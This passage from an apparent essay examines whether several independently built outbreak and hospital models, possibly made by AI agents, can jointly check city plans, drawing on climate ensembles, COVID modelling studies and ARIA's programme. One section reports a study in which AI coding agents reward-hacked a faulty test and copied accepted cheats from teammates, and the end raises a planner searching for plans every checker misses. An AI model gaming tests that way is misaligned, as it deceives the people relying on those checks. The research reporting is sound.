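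The wording of the coordinator's answer also matters. Salako and Strigini note a worry among researchers that a clarification can spread the asking team's view of the problem. If a builder asks how long immunity lasts, the coordinator could reply that records from two other cities suggest about six months, or could tell everyone to add a flow from recovered to susceptible at a rate of 1/180 per day. Besides giving the duration, the second reply imposes one way of modelling it, in which some people lose immunity the day after they recover.

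### What AI agents pick up from one another

AI agents often work with a shared folder or a record of what other agents have done, so a habit can spread quickly among them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. They were told not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

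Agents that worked alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, each agent could open a file that showed its teammates' code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In later experiments, Vaid planted the same cheat in the file and changed only its label. Agents copied the cheat far more often when it was labelled "accepted".

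A barrier between the agents would not have prevented all of the cheating. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The sentence was true and presumably not meant as permission to cheat. Even among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given this sentence, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated without it.

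Reviewing the code didn't stop the spread either. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected work would help. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar problem on a platform that automatically and permanently saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

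Honest agents also used the shared channels to warn others. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. After three rounds, 30 per cent of agents cheated when the planted honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Complete isolation would have prevented both the imitation and the warnings.

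Handing over to a new agent reduced repeat cheating more than giving the same agent a new problem. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

Most of these results come from a single language model, gpt-5.6-luna. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see one. The choice of language model may therefore matter as much as the barrier.

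These percentages are a poor guide to outbreak models because cheating differs from honest modelling error. A reviewer who knows the written rules can recognise a cheat, but may not notice that a builder has left out waning immunity, since that breaks no rule and the reviewer may have forgotten it too. Vaid's agents also could pass the test only by cheating, while a builder usually gains nothing by adopting a colleague's mistake. Honest errors could spread more easily than cheats because they look like good work, or less easily because builders have less reason to copy them.

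The closest equivalent in modelling would be a faulty validation record. Suppose a clerk typed 900 admissions instead of 90 for one day of a past outbreak, and the city accepts only models that reproduce the record. One builder adds an artificial burst of infections on that day, the city accepts the model, and the other builders see how it passed and do the same. Comparing the models' code might not reveal the imitation, because each builder could write their own version, as every agent that cheated did in Vaid's first experiment.

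### Which barriers are worth their cost

While the city is still writing the specification, separating the builders is most useful for finding questions the specification leaves open. If each of five builders independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing that it doesn't mention immunity, the chance that at least one notices is 83 per cent. Shared blind spots would lower that figure, but a group discussion might lower it further if everyone follows the first speaker. The coordinator can ask each builder for a separate list of questions, then send factual answers to everyone and answer questions about technique privately. This stage deserves the most care because, as Littlewood and Strigini report, the general opinion is that the most threatening mistakes arise in requirements and high-level design.

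The barrier between builders should be strict during building. Littlewood and Strigini regard separate development as the most basic way to seek diversity, partly because human errors are to some extent random. It is also easy to arrange for AI agents, since each can have its own session, memory and folder. Builders should still be able to send written questions to epidemiologists and ward managers. Being able to ask questions would have helped with the 777's rudder. If several experts are available, giving each builder a different one prevents one expert's misconception from entering every model. Separate software libraries are worth using only if the second is about as reliable as the first.

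In testing, however, a barrier can withhold useful evidence. Suppose two models both omit waning immunity, and each set of past outbreaks has an even chance of including a second wave that would reveal this. If both builders use the same set, the fault survives in both models half the time. If each uses a different set, it survives in both a quarter of the time, which agrees with Salako and Strigini's first theorem. If both builders use both sets, it still survives in both a quarter of the time, but the chance that any one model keeps it falls from a half to a quarter. Builders should therefore share most test cases. The city should keep a few hidden for a final check, because builders can adjust a model to fit any record they have seen. Vaid similarly recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

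The barrier has to be lifted when the city compares the models, but each builder should hand in a finished version first. If one model then predicts a second wave and the other doesn't, the builders can discuss why, and one of them may correct a mistake. The city should keep the original versions, because once the builders have revised their models together, agreement between the models may only mean that one builder persuaded the other.

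## What parallel scientific models show

Climate scientists and epidemiologists already work much as the city would. Many teams model the same system separately, and someone then compares or combines the results. Like world models, their models have to leave things out, whereas most of the programs in the software experiments followed a specification. Their record is therefore the closest available guide to how much error parallel world models would share. But people built these models, and they read each other's work and chose their own methods.

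### Climate models with common ancestors

Research centres around the world submit simulations of past and future climate to the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) explains that the collection contains whatever the centres with enough resources and interest contribute, with no overall design. Those centres share literature, test data and even sections of code. *Climate model genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) compared CMIP's fifth phase with earlier ones. The poorest models had disappeared and the new ones matched observations better, but most still had strong ties to their predecessors, and some exchanged ideas and code with other models.

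In 2023, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson traced the ancestry of 167 climate models from 38 centres. They focused on the atmosphere code because, as Stanley (2023) notes in *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models*, scientists think clouds cause most of the uncertainty about climate sensitivity. Climate sensitivity is roughly the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually produce. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), the models fell into 14 families. The three largest made up 52 per cent of CMIP's fifth phase and about 70 per cent of its sixth, so by this measure the collection became less varied.

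Shared code often led to similar results. Six models descended from one British atmosphere model had very similar cloud effects, and their climate sensitivity was above average. But the two largest families, with 17 and 14 models, each covered a wide range of sensitivities. Models with the same component can behave differently because each team adjusts the component's settings to suit the rest of its model. Shared code is therefore an imperfect guide to shared errors, much as coming from the same company is for language models.

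### Twenty-four models and their common error

In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) directly measured how much models' errors overlap. They compared 24 models from CMIP's third phase with climate observations from 1979 to 1999, for 35 quantities such as rainfall, cloud cover and wind. At each point on a grid, they subtracted the observed value from the simulated one and divided the difference by the normal variability there, to get a map of each model's errors for each quantity.

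The 24 models' maps looked alike. For winter rainfall, the correlation between each model's map and the average map of all 24 ranged from 0.52 to 0.81. The average correlation between pairs of models was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity.

Pennell and Reichler then estimated how many independent models would contain as much distinct information as the 24. Their main results are 7.5 and 9, from two methods, but these were calculated after removing the average error pattern from every map. When they left it in, the first method gave only three to four. The lower figure is more relevant to a safety check, because adding another model won't reveal an error that nearly every model makes.

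Nine pairs of models were unusually similar even after this removal, and the two models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. But dropping six of these models raised the effective number by less than 10 per cent. Most of the remaining similarity must have come from something less visible than a common centre, such as similar resolutions and similar ways of simplifying clouds.

### The effective number of models

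A formula makes it easier to compare adding models with making them more different. Suppose each of N models predicts peak bed demand with an error that is zero on average and has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average prediction's error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

(Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²)/N² = σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

The average of n independent models would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

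n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Kohli used the same formula to count the independent votes on a panel of AI judges. Ten models with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent votes. As the number of models N grows, the number of independent votes n approaches 1/ρ.

| Number of models | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
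| 24 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

If each model is typically wrong by 20 beds, the average of ten models with independent errors is typically wrong by about 6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 15, and adding more models cannot bring that below 14.

The table gives the best statistical argument for forcing diversity. Four models with a correlation of 0.3 reduce error more than any number with a correlation of 0.5, so a city that can generate models for a dollar or two each should put much more effort into lowering the correlation than into adding models. This assumes that the more varied models are just as good individually. With five models, lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3 gains nothing if the assigned methods also raise each model's error variance by 36 per cent.

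Different measures give different counts. The method that gave Pennell and Reichler three to four models comes from Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues (1999), in *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field*. It uses the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations between models, numbers that show how much of the variation lies along each independent pattern:

n = (Σλ)²/Σλ²

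When every pair has the same correlation, the eigenvalue measure reduces to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ²), which uses ρ squared where the averaging formula uses ρ. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 then count as 3.1 instead of 1.8. An effective number of three to four for 24 models implies a typical correlation of about 0.5, and the averaging formula would count those models as just under two. Both counts are valid because the eigenvalue measure shows how many distinct error patterns the models have, while the averaging formula shows how much averaging them improves on a single model.

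Neither formula applies directly to a joint-acceptance rule, because pairwise correlations don't determine how often every model misses the same hazard.

### Correlated errors without a common mistake

Some correlation would remain even if every model were perfect. Suppose random events make peak demand vary around a true mean μ with variance σ². The real outbreak produces μ + u, and a perfect model that simulates one random outbreak produces μ + v₁. A second perfect model produces μ + v₂. Their errors are v₁ − u and v₂ − u. Each has variance 2σ², and their covariance is σ², because both contain u. The correlation is

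σ²/2σ² = 0.5

Abramowitz and colleagues note that two groups of climate scientists have proposed this value for independent simulations. The result is even odder if each model reports the true mean μ instead of a single run. Each model's error is then −u, so the correlation between errors is 1, and the formula counts any number of perfect models as one. The city still doesn't know how many beds it will need, but the remaining uncertainty comes from the outbreak rather than from any mistake by the builders.

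A high error correlation in one outbreak is therefore poor evidence of a common blind spot. Researchers need many outbreaks or long averages to separate the models' mistakes from chance. Pennell and Reichler averaged the climate over about two decades, which should cancel out most of the weather's effect. Abramowitz and colleagues warn that slower natural variations may survive this averaging because reliable records are short.

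They also point out that a measure based only on the distance between outputs would classify two accurate models as dependent. Comparing errors avoids this problem. Tracing shared components works without any observations, but it requires documentation that many centres don't publish. A study by Boé found that sharing even one identical component made two models' results measurably more alike.

### Weighting and choosing models

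Giving every model equal weight is the simplest practice and still a common one, but it counts a large family of related models many times. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium reports that weighting by ancestry instead lowered the average climate sensitivity in CMIP's sixth phase by about 0.25°C but hardly changed it in the fifth. The Consortium takes ancestry into account when it prepares scenarios for Canada, and started from 16 models that cover 10 of the 14 families.

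For general use, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend one model per institution, but they would leave out a copy submitted by another institution and keep more than one model from the same institution if the models really differ. They are more cautious about weighting models by past accuracy. One study they cite found that choosing models for accuracy without considering how dependent they are on each other can give a worse average than choosing at random. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found no evidence that any subset of models predicted significantly better than the whole collection.

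Climate scientists often test a weighting scheme by treating one model as if it were the real Earth. They fit the weights for the other models to its simulated past, check the weighted average against its simulated future, and repeat the test with each model in turn. This can show that a scheme works only on past data. But it can't reveal an error that all the models share, because the model standing in for the Earth has it too.

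### Seventeen models of one county

*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) reports an exercise that resembles the hospital example. In 2020, 16 groups contributed 17 models of COVID-19 in a typical US county of about 100,000 people. Ten were compartmental models, five followed individuals, and the others included a neural network. Each group estimated the probabilities of five outcomes, including the peak number of hospital patients, under four rules for reopening workplaces.

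The organisers ran two rounds. After the first, they showed everyone all the results without the groups' names, to discourage people from deferring to prominent colleagues, and an independent facilitator led a discussion. The groups turned out to have counted the days of closure from different dates, such as the first day of the stay-at-home order or the start of the forecast. One reopening condition was also so strict that several models never met it, so the organisers changed it. The first round had worked much like separate lists of questions from isolated builders. In the second round, the groups agreed exactly on the length of closure for the two simplest rules.

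The rules ranked mostly the same across the models. Immediate reopening led to the most infections in every model, but the number of infections varied widely. The average of the groups' probability distributions had a median of 48,100 infections with immediate reopening and 8,527 if workplaces stayed closed. In the same average, a county with 200 beds had an 11 per cent chance of running out if workplaces stayed closed and a 34 per cent chance if they reopened two weeks after the peak, although the median number of patients was similar. Individual models tended to cover less than half of the combined uncertainty, so a city that used only one would probably have been too confident.

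Shea and colleagues compared the projections with 84 similar counties that kept a stay-at-home order. The median county reported 48 deaths, and the models' combined median was 73. Half of the counties had between 27 and 71 deaths, well inside the models' range of 12 to 228. This is a reasonable result for an early projection, but outcomes can easily fall within a range that wide, and the comparison covered only one of the four rules. The agreement on rankings is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any epidemic model predicts fewer infections when people have fewer contacts.

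Shea and colleagues looked for assumptions or model structures that predicted a model's rankings or the size of its estimates, and found nothing obvious. They attribute the disagreements between models to causes including different views about which processes to model, different ways of fitting the data, and assumptions that groups later wanted to revise. With only 17 models, they could easily have missed an effect of the formalism.

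The exercise helped prepare for the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which completed 13 rounds in just over a year. Its scenarios have covered vaccine uptake, new variants and waning immunity, so no team had to think of these factors on its own.

### Mixing types or adding models

Forecast hubs collect many teams' predictions for the next few weeks and combine them. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, used the European COVID-19 hub to test whether combining different types of model works better than combining models of one type. They used a year of weekly forecasts of cases and deaths in five countries, and combined sets of the available models by taking the median prediction. They classified the models as mechanistic (simulating how infection spreads), statistical (extrapolating from past numbers) or semi-mechanistic.

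Combinations that mixed model types had no clear advantage over single-type combinations, especially with more than two models. Combinations also did no better when their members' predictions were further apart. Adding models did help, with the largest gains usually between two and four. These results are evidence against the idea that variety is valuable in itself, though there were few single-type combinations to compare.

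This result is less relevant to the hospital plan than it first appears. The forecasts extended only four weeks ahead, too short a time for waning immunity to matter much. The score measured average accuracy, not how often every model missed the same hazard. The median also barely changes if one model in five predicts a second wave, whereas under a joint-acceptance rule that one prediction could block the plan.

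*Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studied forecasts of influenza and COVID-19 in the United States, with 15 to 23 models for each quantity. Every combination of more than three models beat a naive baseline forecast. Going from four to seven models for influenza admissions improved the average score by only 2 per cent, but it reduced the spread between combinations by more than half. The main benefit of extra models was therefore a lower risk of selecting a poor combination by chance. Becker and colleagues point out that part of the reduction is automatic, because larger combinations from the same pool share more models.

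Fox and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing members. The models with the best individual records beat a random combination of the same size 63 per cent of the time, while the combination with the best record as a group did so 88 per cent of the time. This is probably partly because some models compensate for each other's errors, which individual scores don't measure. Becker and colleagues found little benefit from choosing recent top performers, but they ranked models individually and compared the result with the full collection, so the two findings are compatible. Together they support the lesson from pairs of language models that a city should judge its builders by how they perform in combination, not by their labels.

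### Teams that chose their own methods

These teams chose their own methods, so their results are mostly evidence about unforced diversity. Comparing types of model therefore also means comparing the teams that chose them. If statistical forecasts do better, that may be because more experienced teams prefer statistical models, or because teams with little time for the project choose other methods.

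Two forecasting contests show how hard it is to tell which modelling choices affect accuracy. In *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, teams that had competed before generally did better than newcomers, and models that used extra data were less accurate for six of seven targets. Whether statistical or mechanistic models did better depended on the target. *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* evaluated 17 models and found that those with climate data had less skill, even though the disease needs a suitable climate to spread. Climate data might not help such forecasts, or the teams that used it might have built overcomplicated models. Both papers caution that the submitted models cover only a small part of what is possible, so the comparisons may not generalise.

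Letting teams choose their own methods probably also reduces variety. A climate centre has good reasons to reuse a respected atmosphere model, and when many centres do so, a few model families dominate. Assigning methods could prevent this, but we can't tell from the record whether the assigned models would share fewer errors or just be worse. To find out, an organiser would have to assign methods at random to teams of similar skill, which is much easier with AI builders than with research institutes.

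### What agreement is evidence of

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether agreement between imperfect models is a reason to believe what they agree on. The biologist Richard Levins made the classic case that it is in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), where he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model simplifies, but if several models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

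Orzack and Sober replied in 1993 that this works only under conditions that modellers rarely know are met. Whatever all the models imply is true if at least one of them is true. But if all of them may be false, their agreement might reflect a shared assumption rather than the world.

Suppose half of all proposed plans are unsafe, and each outbreak model passes every safe plan but also 10 per cent of the unsafe ones. When one model passes a plan, the probability that the plan is safe rises from 50 to 91 per cent. If a second model with independent errors also passes it, the probability rises to 99 per cent. If the second model passes 60 per cent of the unsafe plans that the first one passes, the probability rises only to 94 per cent, and if it passes all of them, the probability stays at 91. Levins is right that agreement between models can be strong evidence, but its strength depends on how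 much their errors overlap, which can't be determined from the agreement alone.

Wendy Parker applied the question to climate models in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). She examined several arguments for giving special weight to predictions that the models agree on, and found that present-day climate models didn't meet the conditions for any of them. Her conclusion implies that agreement among the models adds little to the evidence for a prediction, though the prediction may still be right and the other evidence for it may be strong.

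Later replies give agreement between models a narrower role. Michael Weisberg, in *Robustness Analysis* (2006), suggests that modellers look for the common structure that produces a shared result. They can then conclude that the result follows wherever that structure exists, and check separately whether it exists in the world. In the county exercise, the common structure would be the assumption that closing workplaces reduces contacts, which researchers could test with data on people's movements.

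Jonah Schupbach's account, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), is the most useful for someone assigning methods. On this account, another model strengthens the case if it can rule out a rival explanation for the earlier models' agreement. Suppose a set of differential equations and a household model both predict no second wave, and someone suspects they agree only because both assume lasting immunity. A model in which immunity wanes would address that suspicion, even if it were otherwise identical to the first, whereas a model in another formalism that still assumed lasting immunity would not. On this view, the city should choose each difference to test a particular doubt about the earlier models. This gives a manager a clear way to pick the next assignment, provided that somebody has already thought of the doubt.

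## Comparing and combining models that differ

A second model can settle a doubt about the first only if someone can compare the two, and this gets harder the more their builders' methods differ. A set of differential equations for the city has four variables. A household model has several for each of 100,000 residents, and a discrete-event model of the hospital may include arriving patients but no infections. Once the models are comparable, the city still needs a rule for combining their results into one decision.

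### Asking, mapping and translating

The simplest way to compare models is to use each one to answer the same question, such as how likely patients are to outnumber staffed beds under a given plan. This doesn't require looking inside the models, so it works for any mixture of formalisms. But some models aren't suited to the question. For example, differential equations without random terms can only give a probability of 0 or 1. Two models can also give the same result for incompatible reasons.

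Mapping each model's state to several shared quantities exposes some of these hidden differences. Suppose two models both predict 120 occupied beds at the peak. The number of occupied beds is roughly daily admissions times the mean stay, and here the models have nothing in common except the product:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions per day | 20 | 10 |
| Mean stay, in days | 6 | 12 |
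| Occupied beds | 120 | 120 |
| Occupied beds if home care shortens every stay by two days | 80 | 100 |

A plan that adds home care and provides 90 beds passes under model A but fails under model B. If the city had compared only the number of beds under the old arrangements, it would have thought the models agreed.

The mapping can introduce an error. The four-compartment equations don't include hospital patients, so someone has to add a rule, such as one bed for every 100 infected people. If the same wrong rule is added to every model, all the models will share an error that didn't come from their builders.

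A third option is to translate the models into a common language so that software can match their parts. The software could then report that only one model has a path from recovered back to susceptible, even if nobody had thought to ask about a second wave. This supplements a comparison of predictions but can't replace it, because two models with seemingly unrelated faults can still fail on the same case.

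*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) sets out mathematics for relating models in this way. It separates a model from its interface, the part through which the model interacts with everything else. Some earlier theories could relate only models with identical interfaces. In this theory, a map between two models comes with a map between their interfaces, so a hospital model that reports patients on each ward can correspond to a citywide model that reports only the total. Such maps can express that one model refines, simplifies or simulates another, and they include the sound abstractions that connect models at different levels of detail.

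### ARIA's common language

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, is trying to build such a language for safety guarantees in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In the programme's original plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) called for a "common generalisation" of many existing modelling languages, including differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets and probabilistic programs. One aim was to connect models from different fields, since a lockdown, for example, changes demand for electricity.

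He also wanted the language to represent two kinds of uncertainty at once. Some unknowns have reasonable probabilities, such as how many patients arrive on a given day. For others, such as whether immunity to a new virus will wane, it may be impossible to justify a probability, in which case a verifier should consider every possibility.

The programme is now building on stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets, which already combine several formalisms and are described in ARIA's *SDCPNs* (2026). Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed them at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to observe in tests. As in an ordinary Petri net, transitions move tokens between places. Each token can also carry data, which can change continuously according to differential equations, with or without random noise, and a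 transition can wait for a random time before it fires.

All the outbreak models described so far would fit. The differential-equation model becomes one token that carries the numbers S, E, I and R. The Markov chain becomes one token per person, with exponentially distributed delays. In the discrete-event model, each patient is a token whose remaining stay counts down to zero, and free beds and nurses are tokens that an admission uses up.

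A model written in a common language can still leave out something important, as one of ARIA's own examples illustrates. In it, a supplier refills customers' tanks of liquid nitrogen. In the plain Petri net, a tank's relief valve opens only when the tank is completely full, which the ordering rule prevents, so the valve can never open. The full version also tracks pressure, which builds up as nitrogen boils off, and the valve on a nearly full tank opens repeatedly. A proof that no gas escapes would be valid for the plain net but wrong about the tank.

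The richer version is also harder to check. For a plain net with finitely many states, software can list every reachable state and prove that none is dangerous. This method no longer applies directly once tokens carry real numbers such as pressures, and ARIA describes guarantees for such models as an open research problem. Translating a small, checkable outbreak model into the full language could therefore make it easier to compare with other models but harder to verify.

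### Where the programme stands

The plan has changed considerably since 2024. It originally included a machine-learning effort to train specialised AI systems to use the language and its tools. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple cancelled that effort shortly before applications for the funding closed, because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says that £18 million moved from the effort to the tools.

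The theoretical work has also narrowed. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post by the mathematician John Baez on the blog Azimuth, reports that only a few of the teams designing formalisms remained in the main project. The project would concentrate on core software, Libkind and Myers's theory, and example applications, with a 300-page account of the whole system due by September 2026. That month, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed several theory projects as closed, while others, including Myers's, continued.

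The programme's applications now centre on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the agency dropped a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes. Epidemiology is still on the programme's list of possible applications. The programme will end in late 2027. Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he remains an adviser. Ammann suggests that in fields like epidemiology, where causes are uncertain, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. That would be useful, but it could miss errors that models share, such as two outbreak models both omitting waning immunity.

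### How a common language could spread errors

Forcing every builder to work in one language from the start would undo much of the benefit of assigning different formalisms, because whatever is awkward to express in that language would tend to be missing from every model. Shared tools could have the same effect. ARIA's Petri net software comes with an AI assistant that helps users describe their field and checks whether they have left out anything relevant. This could improve each model, but builders who all rely on the same assistant will tend to miss the same things.

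A translator can also make two models look more alike than they are. For example, one builder might use "infectious" for everyone who can pass on the virus, while another uses it only for people with symptoms. A translator that matches the words would miss this disagreement. The Topos Institute, where Myers works on the ARIA programme, tries to avoid this. Its *Collaborative modelling* describes relating experts' vocabularies explicitly before joining their models.

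Joining models is a different aim from checking them, however. Topos Institute's *CatColab* describes software that should let people model their part of the world in whatever language suits them, from plain English to partial differential equations, and then combine the results as automatically as possible. The combined model may be better than any of its parts. But as with multi-paradigm modelling, the city would have only one model, with no other to check it against.

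A city can get most of the benefit by having each model translated only after its builder has finished it in the assigned formalism. The city should keep the original and run both versions on the same plans. If their results differ by more than rounding error, the translation is probably faulty, and the city can still rely on the original.

### When correct programs disagree

Correct programs sometimes give different answers. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that when programs make decisions by comparing calculated numbers, no one can guarantee that they will all decide alike. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two correct programs that do the same sum in a different order can get slightly different results. This usually doesn't matter, but close to a threshold it can cause the programs to make different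 decisions.

Suppose a plan closes the schools on the first Monday when the hospital has more than 20 patients with the new infection. On one Monday, one program calculates 20.0000001 patients and another calculates 19.9999999. The schools close that day in the first simulation and a week later in the second, when an outbreak that doubles every week has reached 40 patients. The two programs may predict very different peaks, and the plan may pass in one but fail in the other. More precise arithmetic makes such cases rarer but can't rule them out.

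Kim, Vouk and McAllister (1998) point out another difficulty with allowing a tolerance. If predictions within 5 beds count as equal, then 150 equals 154 and 154 equals 158, but 150 doesn't equal 158. A voting program that looks for two matching answers among these three finds two different majorities. The problem gets worse with more versions. Rounding to the nearest ten doesn't help, because 154.9 becomes 150 and 155.1 becomes 160.

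The city should record the numbers behind every verdict. If one model puts the risk of a shortage at 0.99 per cent and another at 1.01 per cent, they agree about the outbreak and the plan needs a few more beds. If the models differ because of a decision simulated inside them, such as when schools close, the city can run each model twice, once with schools closing on the earlier Monday and once on the later one. The disagreement is harmless if the plan passes in every run.

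### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

Larger disagreements need an explanation. Suppose models A and B predict the same number of infections and the same 15 admissions a day, but A predicts 120 occupied beds and B predicts 180. Comparing their shared quantities in order shows that the models first differ in the mean stay, which is 8 days in A and 12 in B. Running each model with the other's mean stay confirms that nothing else contributes to the gap. Kaplan and Wein used the same kind of swap in the smallpox dispute, when they ran their equations with their opponents' parameters.

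The four-day gap could still have several causes, each with its own remedy.

| Cause | What might have happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | B's builder meant to enter 8 and typed 12 | Correct B and rerun it |
| Ambiguity | A counts only days on an acute ward and B includes rehabilitation, because the specification doesn't define a staffed bed | Clarify the specification for every builder |
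| Difference of assumption | A's builder expects a new drug to shorten stays and B's builder doesn't | Collect evidence, and keep both models until it arrives |

To tell them apart, the city can first compare each program with its builder's written intentions. If a program doesn't do what its builder intended, it has a fault. If both programs do, the city can then ask the builders what they took the specification to require. In the county exercise, an ambiguous specification led groups to count days of closure from different dates. If the builders understood the task the same way and still chose different numbers, they disagree about the world.

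After correcting a world model, the city should rerun the plans it has already judged. Littlewood and colleagues describe a fault as the set of cases that a successful correction turns from failures into successes. Nobody has a list of correct answers for a world model, so the city can't identify that set directly, but it can see which plans' verdicts changed and should reconsider those decisions.

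The builders may treat the outlying model as faulty when the difference is legitimate. If B's builder gives in to save time, the city loses the one model that allowed for longer stays. Shared errors can also go unnoticed, because nobody investigates agreement. If both models took 15 admissions a day from the same outdated study, the comparison would show a perfect match. The city could therefore pick a few verdicts on which the models agree at random and check where the numbers behind them came from.

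### Rules for combining verdicts

Majority voting is the usual rule for redundant programs, and with independent errors it works well. It can do harm when errors overlap in pairs. Suppose three models each miss 10 per cent of hazards, and that three kinds of hazard, each making up 5 per cent of the total, cause all the misses:

| Hazard | Model A | Model B | Model C | Majority vote | Joint acceptance |
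|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity wanes | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses | Catches |
| Care homes are hit first | Misses | Catches | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Many nurses fall ill | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |

A majority vote misses all three kinds of hazard, which make up 15 per cent of hazards, so it does worse than any single model. Joint acceptance lets no hazard through, because one rejection is enough to block the plan.

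If three models each miss 10 per cent of hazards, their misses total 30 percentage points. A hazard gets past a majority vote only if at least two models miss it, so the vote can miss at most 30/2, or 15 per cent, of hazards. With five such models, at least three must miss a hazard, so the limit is 50/3, or about 17 per cent. Joint acceptance never misses more hazards than the best single model does.

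But joint acceptance raises the rate of false alarms. If each of three models wrongly rejects 5 per cent of safe plans, and these errors are independent, the chance that at least one model rejects a given safe plan is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent.

| Rule | Hazards missed in the example | Hazards missed if errors were independent | Safe plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 10% | 5% |
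| Majority of three | 15% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Joint acceptance by three | 0% | 0.1% | 14% |

Which rule is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If 100 of every 1,000 proposed plans are unsafe, joint acceptance in the example stops 15 more unsafe plans than the vote but rejects about 122 more safe ones. It is the better rule if a missed hazard is more than about eight times as harmful as a false alarm, which seems likely for a hospital that could run out of beds. If the errors were independent, joint acceptance would stop fewer than three extra unsafe plans, and a missed hazard would have to be about 45 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify using it.

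The share of safe plans rejected rises quickly with more builders, reaching 40 per cent with ten models whose false alarms are independent. A city with that many models could respond to a single objection by tracing the source of the disagreement before rejecting the plan. This would save many safe plans, but it would also let someone explain away a correct warning.

Averaging the models' risk estimates makes the result depend on how high each estimate is. Suppose two models put the risk of a shortage at 0.2 per cent and a third puts it at 10 per cent. The average is about 3.5 per cent, so the plan fails. If the third model's estimate is 2 per cent, the average is 0.8 per cent and the plan passes. In a group of 20, one estimate of 10 per cent and nineteen of 0.2 per cent average 0.69 per cent, so the plan passes despite the high estimate. Averaging works better for forecasts, where errors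 in both directions cancel out, than for finding a hazard that only one builder has noticed.

A worst-case bound takes the least favourable value that any model gives. If the city applies it to each model's overall risk, the rule is the same as joint acceptance, because the highest risk is below 1 per cent only if all of them are. Applying it to each quantity separately is stricter. Suppose A predicts 150 patients and 170 staffed beds, while B predicts 120 patients but only 130 staffed beds, because more nurses are ill. The plan passes under each model but fails in the worst case, which combines 150 patients with 130 beds. If A's patient forecast and B's bed forecast are correct, the bound reveals a shortage that neither model predicts. But with many quantities, the combined worst case soon becomes one that no builder considers possible, and almost every plan fails.

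The choice between averaging and using the worst case also depends on the kind of uncertainty, which is why Dalrymple wanted a language that could express both. Averaging requires weights. A city with long admissions records can justify weights for different forecasts of daily arrivals, but it has no such basis for estimating how likely immunity is to wane.

A single program applies whichever rule is chosen, so an error in that program affects every decision. arc42's *n version redundancy*, a reference for software architects, therefore advises keeping the voting program simple and verifying it separately. Joint acceptance makes this easier because the program only has to check that there were no rejections.

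### A planner that searches for agreement

The figures above don't account for a planner that keeps proposing cheaper plans until one passes. Such a search favours the cases that every model gets wrong, so even a very low average correlation between the models' errors can be misleading.

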